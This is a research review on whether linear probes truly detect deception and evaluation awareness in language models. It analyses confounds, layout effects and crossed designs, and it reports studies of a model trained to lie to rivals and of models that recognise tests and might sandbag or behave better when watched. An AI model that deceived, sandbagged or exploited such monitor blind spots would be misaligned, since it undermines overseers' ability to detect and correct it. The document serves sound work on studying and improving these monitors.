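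1. The probe predicts the labels of held-out examples.
2. The labels track the state.
3. Nothing else in the data predicts the labels as well.
4. Therefore, the probe reads the state.

The first premise can fail when a researcher tests probes on many layers and reports only the best result. On 200 test examples, half of them deceptive, a probe that guesses at random has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If a researcher tried such a probe on each of a model's 80 layers, and the layers' errors were independent, the best accuracy would be about 59% on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids it.

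Held-out examples can also be too similar to the training examples. If both come from one template, a high score supports the premise only for that template. Gupta and colleagues cite findings by Levinstein and Herrmann (*Philosophical Studies*) and by Kirch and colleagues that probes can become unreliable when the data changes, for example through negation or a change of subject.

The second premise fails when the labels record something other than the state. In the auditing example, "deceptive" means that the model followed an instruction to conceal a loss, which it might do without itself aiming to mislead the auditor. Some labels also lack a clear factual basis. Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of the scenario prompts in DeceptionBench, a set of deception tests, did not contain the facts needed to judge the answer.

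The third premise is the hardest to establish, because it covers features that nobody has thought of. Even for known features, showing that the probe beats each one separately is not enough. Suppose answer length, politeness and the number of hedging words each predict the label correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of the three is right 78% of the time, so a probe with 78% accuracy could beat each feature while detecting only those three. If a surface feature predicts the labels as well as the probe does, that does not prove the probe uses it, but the probe's accuracy is no longer evidence that it reads the state rather than the feature.

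Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion might not follow. Neuroscientists make a similar inference when they train classifiers on brain scans. If a classifier can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they take that as strong evidence that the patterns represent the information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this the "decoder's dictum". Its defenders assume that a linear classifier works much as neurons do when they read the activity of other neurons, so the brain could use whatever the classifier uses. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a classifier can resemble the brain in this way and still rely on differences that the brain does not use.

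Their main example is the primary visual cortex, where neurons represent the orientation of lines. Classifiers can decode orientation from scans of this region, although the scans are too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that code for it. Researchers disagree about whether the classifiers use small irregularities in how the scanner samples the columns, a bias in the brain's map of the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the picture. So a classifier can correctly predict a property from a region that represents it and still rely on something other than that representation.

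The level of accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. In one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues describe, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5, a region specialised for motion. In another, classifiers could not decode face identity from scans of a macaque brain region, although single-cell recordings showed that the region strongly represents it. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

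*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a language model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. A probe's success on held-out examples shows only that the first criterion is met.

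To test whether a model uses some information in its activations, Harding would reduce that information, leave everything else in the activations unchanged, and see whether the model's performance suffers. For example, the language model BERT has to choose between "waves" and "wave" in the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us". If BERT uses information about whether the nouns are singular or plural, removing it should make the two words about equally likely. But the intervention might also damage information about the sentence's structure, which could have the same result.

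*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. But a model's errors are useful for checking a probe of its beliefs. If a model mistakes a real customer's question for a test, a probe that detects the model's belief should also classify the question as a test, contrary to the true label. If the probe matches the true label even when the model is mistaken, it is detecting something other than the model's belief.

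### Where the comparison with EEG breaks down

Two people under the same lamp can differ in sleepiness because one of them slept badly. An EEG may pick up that difference, which an onlooker could not learn from any description of the room. A language model with fixed weights has nothing that corresponds to a bad night. Its activations at token t are a function of the tokens up to that point:

h_t = f(x₁, …, x_t)

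Here f is the network with its weights. Running the same model on the same tokens twice produces the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, and the same probe score. Generation usually involves some random sampling, but each sampled token becomes part of the text, so the activations of two runs on the same prompt differ only after their tokens do.

This limits what a probe can add in the auditing example. A probe may distinguish a deceptive figure from a mistaken one because the model has also processed an instruction that the auditor has not seen, telling it to conceal the loss. If the entire text were identical, including the instruction, the same model would be in the same state both times, so the probe would find no difference.

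Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, prove a general version of this point using *mutual information*:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a label T, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after observing the activations R. For a label that is "deceptive" half the time, H(T) is 1 bit. Processing a text cannot add information about the label, so a sentence's activations hold no more information about the label than the sentence does. If every sentence produces different activations, they hold just as much, because the sentence can in principle be recovered from them.

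The same reasoning covers an untrained network like the one that Alain and Bengio probed, as long as different sentences produce different activations.

A probe can detect "more than surface features" in one of two senses. In the first, it responds to a function of the text that simple features do not capture, such as whether an answer contradicts a ledger forty pages earlier, which counting words won't reveal. Pimentel and colleagues measure this kind of advantage as a gain, which is the uncertainty left by a simple feature minus the uncertainty left by the activations.

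The initial uncertainty about the grammatical relations between English words was 4.48 bits. Vectors that represented each word without its context reduced it to 1.00 bit, and BERT's activations reduced it to 0.45. BERT's gain over those vectors was therefore 0.55 bits, or 12% of the initial uncertainty. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the gain in English was only 4%, and BERT showed no gain in six of the eleven languages tested. A part-of-speech probe can thus score highly when most of the information comes from the word itself.

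The gain always depends on which simple features the researcher chose. If the comparison is with an ideal classifier that reads the whole text, the gain is zero.

The other sense concerns different models processing the same text. A company might train one model to hide losses and another to report them. The two models could have different activations on the same harmless opening question, because their weights affect the state but do not appear in the text.

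Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, shows that access to information beyond the transcript, such as activations, can improve a monitor only on claims the transcript does not settle. These include claims about secrets trained into a model's weights. Denamganaï cites a tool by Karvonen and colleagues that recovered such secrets from activations, although the conversations did not contain them. Researchers can also create two internal states for the same transcript by steering, or adding a direction to the activations while the model runs.

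Comparing models can also introduce confounds. If the company trains one model on stories about hidden losses and leaves the other unchanged, their activations may differ because of the stories' style. A probe that separates the two models might detect the effect of that style rather than a disposition to hide losses.

### Objections to the distinction

Confounds are much easier to test for in language models than in people. A researcher can store the complete text given to a model, change one word and run the model again with no memory of the first run. A person's brain state also depends on its inputs, and a complete record of her body and history might in principle determine how sleepy she is, but nobody has such a record or can return her to yesterday evening and change one thing. Because the complete text is available for a model, a classifier given only that text is a fair baseline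 for any probe.

A probe can be useful even when the text already contains all the information, because information can be present and still hard to extract. The number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but finding them takes work. Ritchie and colleagues quote the neuroscientist David Cox making this point about vision. The cells leading out of the retina carry all the information the visual system can act on, but not in a form that can easily guide action.

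A language model may turn a long text into activations that let a simple probe detect a contradiction a human reader would miss. Pimentel and colleagues accept that probes may measure how easy information is to extract, and urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously. Easy extraction does not rule out a confound, because surface features can be easy to extract too.

For a single model with fixed weights, surface features and states are both functions of the text, so the difference between them is one of degree. It still matters when someone rewrites the text. Replacing lettered options with prose removes the layout but leaves the question intact. An answer that contradicts the ledger still contradicts it after being translated into French, set in another font or reworded, so a probe that detected the contradiction should give roughly the same score each time.

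Engineers might answer that none of this matters if the surface feature and the state always occur together in use. Ritchie and colleagues discuss a similar case, brain–machine interfaces, which decode brain activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb. Designers of these interfaces care little whether the decoder uses the same information as the brain, because their aim is to move the cursor or limb. By the same reasoning, a probe that raises an alarm can be useful even if it detects only vocabulary.

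That is a good argument for judging an alarm by its results. But a developer whose deception probe misses a lie may never find out, whereas someone using an artificial arm sees at once when it misses the cup and can correct it. If users or models change their vocabulary, the probe can stop working without any visible sign.

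## Why a linear probe follows the strongest feature correlated with its label

The more weight a deception probe puts on vocabulary, the more likely it is to fail when the vocabulary changes. If certain words and deception always occur together in the training data, the labels don't indicate which of the two the researcher wants to detect. The fitting procedure puts weight on both, and more on the one that is easier to distinguish from noise in the activations. A short calculation shows how this affects the probe's output when the words occur without deception, or deception without the words.

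### A model with two features

The calculation is an idealised illustration, not a measurement of any language model. Let y_A be the state, with +1 for a deceptive answer and −1 for an honest one. Let y_B be a surface feature, with +1 if the prompt contains the word "conceal" and −1 if it does not. Suppose the activations are

h = y_A a + y_B b + noise

The vector a is the effect of the state on the activations, and b is the effect of the word. The noise stands for everything else that differs between texts. It is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number in h varies and which numbers vary together. The model assumes that the two effects add up, that the noise has the same distribution for every kind of example, that both labels are equally common and that training data are unlimited.

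In the training data, y_A always equals y_B, so the activations average a + b for deceptive examples and −(a + b) for honest ones. The linear probe that best separates them is the *linear discriminant*, with a threshold of zero:

w = Σ⁻¹(a + b)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on noisy directions. Logistic regression, which fits the sigmoid probe in the auditing example, gives the same direction under these assumptions.

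Now take an off-diagonal example, a deceptive answer to a prompt without the word "conceal". Its activations average a − b, so its average score is

w·(a − b) = (a + b)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − b) = aᵀΣ⁻¹a − bᵀΣ⁻¹b

The terms that mix a and b cancel, leaving the squared size of the state's effect minus the squared size of the word's effect, both measured relative to the noise. If the word's effect is larger, the average score is negative, and the probe classifies most deceptive answers of this kind as honest. By symmetry, it classifies most honest answers to prompts with "conceal" as deceptive.

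For example, suppose each activation vector has only two components, with a = (1, 0), b = (0, 3) and independent noise of variance 1 in each component, so that Σ is the identity matrix. The weights are then (1, 3). On deceptive examples like those in the training set, the average score is 1 + 9 = 10, with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, and the probe is right 99.9% of the time. On off-diagonal examples, the average score is 1 − 9 = −8, and the probe is right 0.6% of the time. A test set from the same source as the training set would show the 99.9% accuracy but not the failure on off-diagonal examples.

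The noise matters as much as the size of the effect. If the second number had a noise standard deviation of 6 instead of 1, the word's term would shrink from 9 to 9/36 = 0.25. The state's term would then be larger, and the probe would classify about 75% of off-diagonal examples correctly.

### Partial agreement and crossed designs

Real datasets usually contain some exceptions. Suppose the word and the state agree in 90% of the training examples, and the label follows the state in the other 10%. The average activation for deceptive examples becomes a + 0.8b. The word now varies among examples with the same label, which raises the variance of the second number from 1 to 4.24. The discriminant's weight on that number is therefore 2.4 ÷ 4.24, or about 0.57, while its weight on the first stays at 1.

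| Training data | Weights on state and word | Accuracy where they agree | Accuracy where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 1 and 3 | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Agree in 90% of examples | 1 and 0.57 | 99.1% | 27% |
| Crossed design | 1 and 0 | 84% | 84% |

With 10% exceptions, the discriminant probe still does worse than guessing on the off-diagonal examples. Logistic regression no longer gives the same result. It puts less weight on the word and gets about half of these examples right, which is better but still useless for a monitor.

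In a crossed design, the word carries no information about the label, so the best probe gives it no weight. Its accuracy is 84% on every kind of example, which is the most the state's own effect allows at this noise level. A fall from 99.9% to 84% therefore does not mean that the control damaged the probe. But a researcher who compared the two probes on the original test data would pick the confounded one.

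*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a case of complete agreement in a real language model. In its game, the system prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In ally conversations, the true value and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be reading either. In rival conversations, the two are always opposite.

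Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, until it lied to every rival. A probe for the true value, trained only on conversations with allies, had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals at the model's last layer, so its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 at the same layer, so the activations still contained the true value. The first probe's reversed ranking therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth from probes.

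The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the value, the probe may have read a copy that the model retained. The experiment therefore shows that a reversed score does not prove that the information is missing, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The competing feature also need not be a surface feature, since in this experiment it was the answer the model was about to give.

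At earlier layers, the probe trained on ally conversations ranked the rival ones perfectly. The true value may have affected the activations more than the model's upcoming answer did at those layers, and less at later ones. The reversal also didn't occur in every model. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the secret value, the probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

### Which features have large effects

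The calculation doesn't show whether states such as deception have smaller effects on activations than surface features do, but studies of how networks learn suggest that they might. According to *Representation biases* (2025), networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, and the features they learn first tend to dominate their activations. A complex feature can also be spread over many directions, with less variance along each one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that these differences affect which feature a model uses when someone trains it on another classification task.

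In August 2026, researchers published a direct comparison of 37 features of text, including layout, spelling, style, subject matter, and behaviour such as lying or refusing a request. In one test, they trained a classifier to separate Spanish passages with code from English passages without it. They then ran the classifier on Spanish passages without code and English passages with code to see whether it followed the language or the presence of code.

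Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages. Both classes used the same list of topics so that topic would not predict the label. A program later added some features, including leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Another Claude model then labelled each feature separately to check that the passages had the intended properties. The researchers matched the test passages for length, but not the training passages.

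Of the possible pairs of features, 663 could be combined in all four ways. The researchers trained on each pair in two arrangements, for example Spanish code against English prose and English code against Spanish prose, which made 1,326 contests. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. In each contest, the researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations and also fine-tuned the whole model to answer with the right label.

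They measured the outcome in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the classifier gives to one label over the other. A value of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1. They then looked for one number per feature, its *feature strength*, such that the difference between two features' strengths predicts the average log-odds on the off-diagonal passages. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict the result of a match.

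The ratings also predicted the outcomes of contests that weren't used to calculate them. For probes, R² was 0.85 and the ratings predicted the winner in 96.5% of pairs. For fine-tuning, R² was 0.74 and they predicted the winner in 92.4% of pairs. Passage length predicted the winner only 53% of the time, and paragraph layout 50%.

The calculation predicts a single rating for each feature. The discriminant's log-odds are twice its score, so their average for the off-diagonal example is 2aᵀΣ⁻¹a − 2bᵀΣ⁻¹b, which is the first feature's rating minus the second's. In the example with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 3), the ratings are 2 and 18, and the difference is −16. The researchers give a similar argument, and their measurements support it. A feature's strength for a probe closely followed how far the feature moved the average activations. The relationship was much weaker for fine-tuning.

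Language and leetspeak were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim), harmful advice and a writer's references to itself as an AI were among the weakest. Language was much weaker in the middle layers, but lying and sycophancy ranked near the bottom at every depth, so choosing another layer would not have fixed a probe for them. Intensifying the losing feature, for instance by making every sentence of a passage false, also did little. It moved the probe's log-odds by an average of only 0.22, compared with gaps that were often between 5 and 20, and changed the winner in only one of 663 contests.

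The researchers added an instruction that named the intended feature and asked the model to ignore everything else. This usually moved fine-tuned models towards the named feature, but it didn't work for probes. Putting the instruction before the passage hardly changed the activations the probe was given. The labels are the only part of a probe's training that indicates the intended feature, and in these experiments they fitted both features equally well.

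Larger models changed the fine-tuning results more than the probe results. With Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-related features became stronger in fine-tuning, especially harmful advice, and naming the intended feature worked even for lying. On a sample of 100 pairs, probes ranked the features in almost the same order in four other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99.

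These results need independent confirmation. Humans designed the experiments, but an AI research system did most of the work, and nobody reviewed its code in detail. The researchers rated the project's rigour slightly below that of a mid-project update from MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. The person who wrote it up thought the overall story had about an 80% chance of being correct, but that at least one conclusion was probably wrong. They worried most about how the passages were generated.

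"Lying" in these experiments also means something narrower than deception. It means that a passage written by another model asserted something false. Qwen3-1.7B only read the passage, and it may not always have detected that a claim was false. The effect on a model's activations could be larger or smaller when the model itself is misleading someone. The low rating for lying is a reason to expect trouble from confounded deception data, but it does not measure how strongly a model's own intention to deceive affects its activations.

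### Weight on a feature that adds no accuracy

In the two-feature example, the probe gives weight to the word because doing so improves accuracy on the training data. But a probe can use an irrelevant feature even when this doesn't improve accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* under favourable conditions, where one set of numbers in the activations separates the labels perfectly and a different set holds the irrelevant feature.

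Kumar and colleagues studied *max-margin* classifiers, which choose the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. They proved that such a probe gives an irrelevant feature some weight whenever that feature correctly predicts the label for the examples nearest the boundary, even if it doesn't for any others. Logistic regression without a penalty on its weights approaches the max-margin boundary if the data are perfectly separable and training continues long enough.

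Four examples show why a max-margin probe can use an irrelevant feature. In each pair below, the first number is the state and the second is the irrelevant feature. The positive examples are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the first number always gives the right label, but a probe that uses only that number has a boundary at a distance of 1 from the nearest examples. The max-margin probe weights both numbers equally because this increases the distance to 1.41. It then misclassifies a new positive example at (1, −2), because the sum is −1.

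The proof shows that the weight on the irrelevant feature is nonzero but doesn't show that it is large. To see the practical effect, Kumar and colleagues used probes for concept erasure, the removal of a property from activations. One of their tests used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. They trained a classifier to detect contradictions without using negation. Then they trained a probe for negation, removed the direction it used from the activations, and repeated the process.

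Removing negation reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance at every nonzero level of correlation tested between negation and contradiction, even though it should have had no effect. Accuracy held up only when the two were uncorrelated. The negation probes had also learned the features that indicate contradiction, so the erasure removed those too. A researcher applying Harding's removal test would have wrongly concluded that this classifier relied on negation.

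*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes for concepts often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that are only correlated with the concept.

### Where the calculation stops holding

**Overlapping and interacting effects.** The terms that mix a and b cancel even when the two vectors point in similar directions, so overlap alone does not change which feature the probe follows. However, overlap can make a crossed design fail, even though that design trains on all four combinations equally. If a = (1, 0) and b = (3, 0), both features change only the first coordinate. A deceptive answer without the word "conceal" then averages −2 on that coordinate, and an honest answer with the word averages +2. The linear discriminant classifies only about 2% of such examples correctly.

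The calculation also predicts that reversing how two features are paired does not change which one the probe follows. This was almost always true of the probes in the August experiments, but fine-tuned models sometimes switched features. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones followed mood. When the researchers paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, it followed confidence. Such switches were more common when the two features overlapped in the activations, although overlap did not always produce one.

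The state might also change the activations differently depending on the surface feature, as seems to happen with alpha power and eye closure. If the state and the surface feature always agree in training, this interaction is constant, and the probe absorbs it into its threshold. On off-diagonal examples, where the two disagree, the interaction has the opposite sign, which shifts all their scores in the same direction. A probe could then classify deceptive answers without "conceal" correctly but misclassify honest answers that contain it, so a researcher has to test both groups.

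The deception probe in the auditing example has 800 training examples and may have several thousand weights. With so little data, a researcher cannot estimate Σ accurately, and many directions separate the training examples perfectly. The usual solution is to penalise large weights. A heavy penalty makes the weights approximately proportional to a + b instead of Σ⁻¹(a + b), so a feature's raw effect matters more than its effect relative to the noise.

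This can reverse the result. In the example where the second number's noise has a standard deviation of 6, the discriminant gets 75% of off-diagonal examples right, but a heavily penalised probe returns to weights in the ratio 1 to 3 and gets only 33% right. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the penalty favours directions in which the activations vary most. Rescaling the activations to equal variance in every direction before fitting removes this preference. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, rescaling raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 13.5 percentage points. On MultiNLI it made no significant difference, perhaps because negation words are not a high-variance feature.

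Holstege and colleagues also simulated data in which the intended feature alone predicted almost every label. The competing feature agreed with the label in 90% of the 1,000 examples and had five times the scale of the intended feature. Once the vectors contained enough dimensions of pure noise, logistic regression relied on the competing feature for most examples and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. It therefore classified the training set correctly but failed on new exceptions.

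With unlimited data, only the share of exceptions matters, but in the August experiments their number mattered instead. Earlier work also found that limited data pulls classifiers towards a competing feature. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studied linear classifiers on tasks where the intended feature is simple and always right. It traced their reliance on a competing feature to the geometry of a finite sample and to limited training time. When neither cause was present, the classifiers did not use that feature.

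Probe directions that fit one set of conversations equally well can give very different results on another. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with various instructions to deceive rivals. For one set of instructions, a probe trained on ally conversations under those instructions and a probe carried over from the default instructions were both 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations. On the same set of rival conversations, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second had 0.986.

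Some researchers use non-linear probes, which replace the weighted sum with a small neural network that can combine features in more complicated ways. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) compared how much classifiers rely on a feature with how much an ideal classifier would. Each classifier was given an intended feature that was right 90% of the time and a less reliable one with a much larger scale. Linear models stayed close to the ideal. Adding a single non-linear layer made them rely too much on the larger-scale feature, and deeper networks generally relied on it more.

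That result seems to conflict with the tendency of penalised linear probes to rely on high-variance directions, but the data differ. Hermann and colleagues had 3,200 training examples for vectors of 100 numbers, enough for a linear model to correct for the difference in scale. Their ideal classifier also uses the competing feature to the extent that it helps, so a linear model can be "unbiased" in their sense and still fail when the correlation changes.

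A non-linear probe is necessary when the state depends on a combination of features that no weighted sum can capture. For example, a yes-or-no answer is false when it differs from the correct answer, so neither answer alone shows whether it is false. If the activations represent only the two answers separately, a is zero and a linear probe can learn only the surface feature. A network could learn the combination, but *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a simple competing feature can keep a two-layer network from learning that combination during training. When that feature's correlation with the label is as strong as possible, it always ends up dominating.

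## Prompt format and probes for evaluation awareness

Many benchmark questions state a self-contained problem and list lettered answers, while users' messages are usually looser and more conversational. If a researcher trains a probe to separate tests from ordinary use, a prompt's layout therefore matches its label in almost every example. The two-feature calculation predicts that the probe will follow whichever of the two has the larger effect on the activations.

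*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers worry that a model with this ability could behave better during a safety test than in deployment, or deliberately fail a test of dangerous skills (sandbagging).

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask a model whether a transcript comes from an evaluation or from deployment. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues in which leading models made this classification with an AUROC of about 0.83, against an upper bound of about 0.92 for people. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) updates the method with 413 evaluation and 333 deployment transcripts. However, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the question itself suggests a test.

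Counting how often a model mentions a test unprompted can also mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6. When the UK AI Security Institute asked after each interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, identified 12.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned testing unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A probe might detect awareness that a model does not mention.

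### The evidence for an internal signal

Nguyen and colleagues built probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They derived their preferred probe from 203 questions, such as whether the model knew it was being evaluated, each with "yes" and "no" as lettered options. They ran each question twice, once followed by each answer, and obtained the probe's direction by subtracting the average activations for one answer from those for the other. Both versions had the same layout, so layout could not have determined the direction.

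Nguyen and colleagues then used the probe to score 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels each prompt as testing or deployment. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness rather than merely exploiting spurious correlations.

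With a threshold chosen on SAD, the probe also reached high accuracy on several other sets of benchmark questions and user requests. It classified all the prompts from an insider-trading scenario as test-like, along with 94% of those from a sandbagging test and 81% from a role-playing test, but only 37% from a fourth deception test. If the probe works as intended, the model already represents many safety tests as artificial.

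This transfer to another kind of text is better evidence than a high score on more questions of the original kind. But Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts classified as tests often contained more structure or formatting. Consistent with this, some of the user requests that the probe misclassified were short puzzles about lists of numbers, which resemble maths benchmark items.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the same contrastive questions and SAD prompts to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they selected the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5. This distance grew with model size roughly as a power law, and they proposed using the trend to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models.

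By this measure, an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7, although the ranking is reversed. Chaudhary and colleagues also excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because earlier work suggested that their training data included benchmark questions. For GPT-OSS-20B, the score depended heavily on the chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's. With the same weights and questions, the developer's default template gave a much higher peak than two alternatives.

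### What the SAD prompts can show

The test prompts in SAD are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are real user requests. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a text-only baseline on word counts that recovered the labels with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "choices" indicated a test, while "write", "message" and "me" indicated deployment. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595, close to the baseline that Nguyen and colleagues had reported. The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues therefore ruled out length and special characters, which are weak cues, but did not test word choice, which predicts the labels almost perfectly.

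Unlike the probe, the word counter was trained on SAD's labels, which gives it an advantage. But a direction related to vocabulary or layout could also do well on these prompts.

Noël then measured how well a direction without any information about evaluation would do. Noël started with released probes from Manek (2026), *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, which were built from 204 paired questions. For each pair, Noël kept the difference between the two activation vectors but chose its sign at random, which made the average direction meaningless. At the best layer, which the original method also uses, these directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. A meaningless direction therefore normally scores well above zero on this test.

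The wording used to build a probe also affects its results. Noël wrote six prompts that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as deployment, then tested all 36 pairings with identical task text. Depending on the pairing, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size across four Qwen2.5 models ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Changing only the deployment wording could move it from +0.94 to −0.82.

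Correlations over four models can easily be unstable, but these were not just random variation. Noël found a similar trend for each wording on separate halves of the test prompts, and both positive and negative trends also appeared in two other model families. Probe directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different wordings averaged 0.37.

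Other results cast doubt on a simple relationship between model size and probe performance. Manek found that the best AUROC did not rise steadily with size in the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, and sometimes fell. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, probed 35 models on the same SAD prompts and got their highest AUROC, 0.86, from a model with only 1 billion parameters.

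When Noël subtracted the score expected by chance from choosing the best layer, the correlation with model size in Chaudhary and colleagues' own data fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. Noël did not do the random-sign check, which would have required running models of up to 70 billion parameters. Evaluation awareness may increase with model size, but larger models could also just separate multiple-choice questions from chat more clearly.

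### Devbunova's crossed design

Devbunova tested the influence of format directly with four sets of prompts. Two sets kept the usual formats, with benchmark items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (general knowledge, school science and arithmetic) as evaluation prompts and the first messages of conversations that users had shared on ShareGPT as deployment prompts. The other two sets swapped the formats. The deployment prompts that looked like tests were ShareGPT messages that the language model DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The evaluation prompts that looked like conversation were the opening turns of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

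The benchmark items had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages. Devbunova divided the benchmark items into 30 length bins and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts in each of these two sets. The MuTual turns were shorter, and the rewritten messages were slightly longer.

The standard probe was a logistic regression on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained only on the benchmark items and the original ShareGPT messages. The table shows the percentage of prompts that this probe and a second one, trained on all four sets, each classified as evaluation at layer 24.

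| Prompts | Format | Label | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K items | benchmark | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| ShareGPT messages | free-form | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | benchmark | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MuTual opening turns | free-form | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The standard probe classified prompts almost entirely by format. Its results were nearly the same at every layer reported, from 8 to 31, so choosing a different layer would not have helped. Formal language was not the cause, since the probe classified about 0% of the ShareGPT messages as evaluation when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic tone but kept them free-form.

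When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote prompts as multiple-choice questions, it sometimes filled in an answer. These unintended answers hid much of the format's influence on the probe, which classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed the answers and 94–95% afterwards.

These results show that the standard probe fails to identify a prompt's source once the format changes, but it may still read the model's belief correctly, because layout can influence that belief. Llama might reasonably take a rewritten message for an exam question and a line of everyday dialogue for ordinary conversation. A perfect probe for that belief could then produce the same percentages as the standard one.

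### Does training on all four sets solve the problem?

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned to distinguish evaluation from deployment regardless of format. The design removes the simple rule that benchmark format means evaluation, but the two labels still have different sources. The evaluation prompts all come from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual, while the deployment prompts all come from ShareGPT, either directly or through DeepSeek-V3.

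A probe needs only to separate published benchmark items from DeepSeek-V3's rewrites, and MuTual dialogue from ShareGPT requests, to get the results in the table. It could do the first from habits of phrasing and the second by telling small talk from requests for help. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers per token, so a linear probe can combine many such cues.

The test could not detect this because all the sources appeared in both the training and test data, as the picture blocks did in the first EEG image experiment. Devbunova trained the second probe on 80% of the pooled prompts and tested it on the other 20%.

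The perfect result on MuTual is the most suspicious. An opening line about last night's concert contains no obvious sign of a test, so the probe is probably detecting the style of MuTual dialogue. Alternatively, MuTual may have been in Llama's training data, and Llama may have learned to associate it with benchmarks. New dialogues in the same style would help separate these explanations, since the model could not have memorised them.

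Neither probe classified as evaluation any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests used in safety tests. This makes the second probe hard to interpret. A probe that detects where prompts come from should have flagged these requests, since they are also test items. But the second probe did flag every line of MuTual, which it should not have done if it detected what the model can infer from the text.

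A more decisive experiment would draw the prompts for each label from several sources and rewrite them all with the same model. DeepSeek-V3 could turn MMLU questions into chat messages and ShareGPT messages into exam questions, and also reword both in their original formats, so that its style occurred equally often with both labels. The researcher would train the probe on these prompts and test it on sources it had not seen, such as the science benchmark GPQA and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A text-only baseline, trained and tested in the same way, would show whether vocabulary alone was enough to predict the label.

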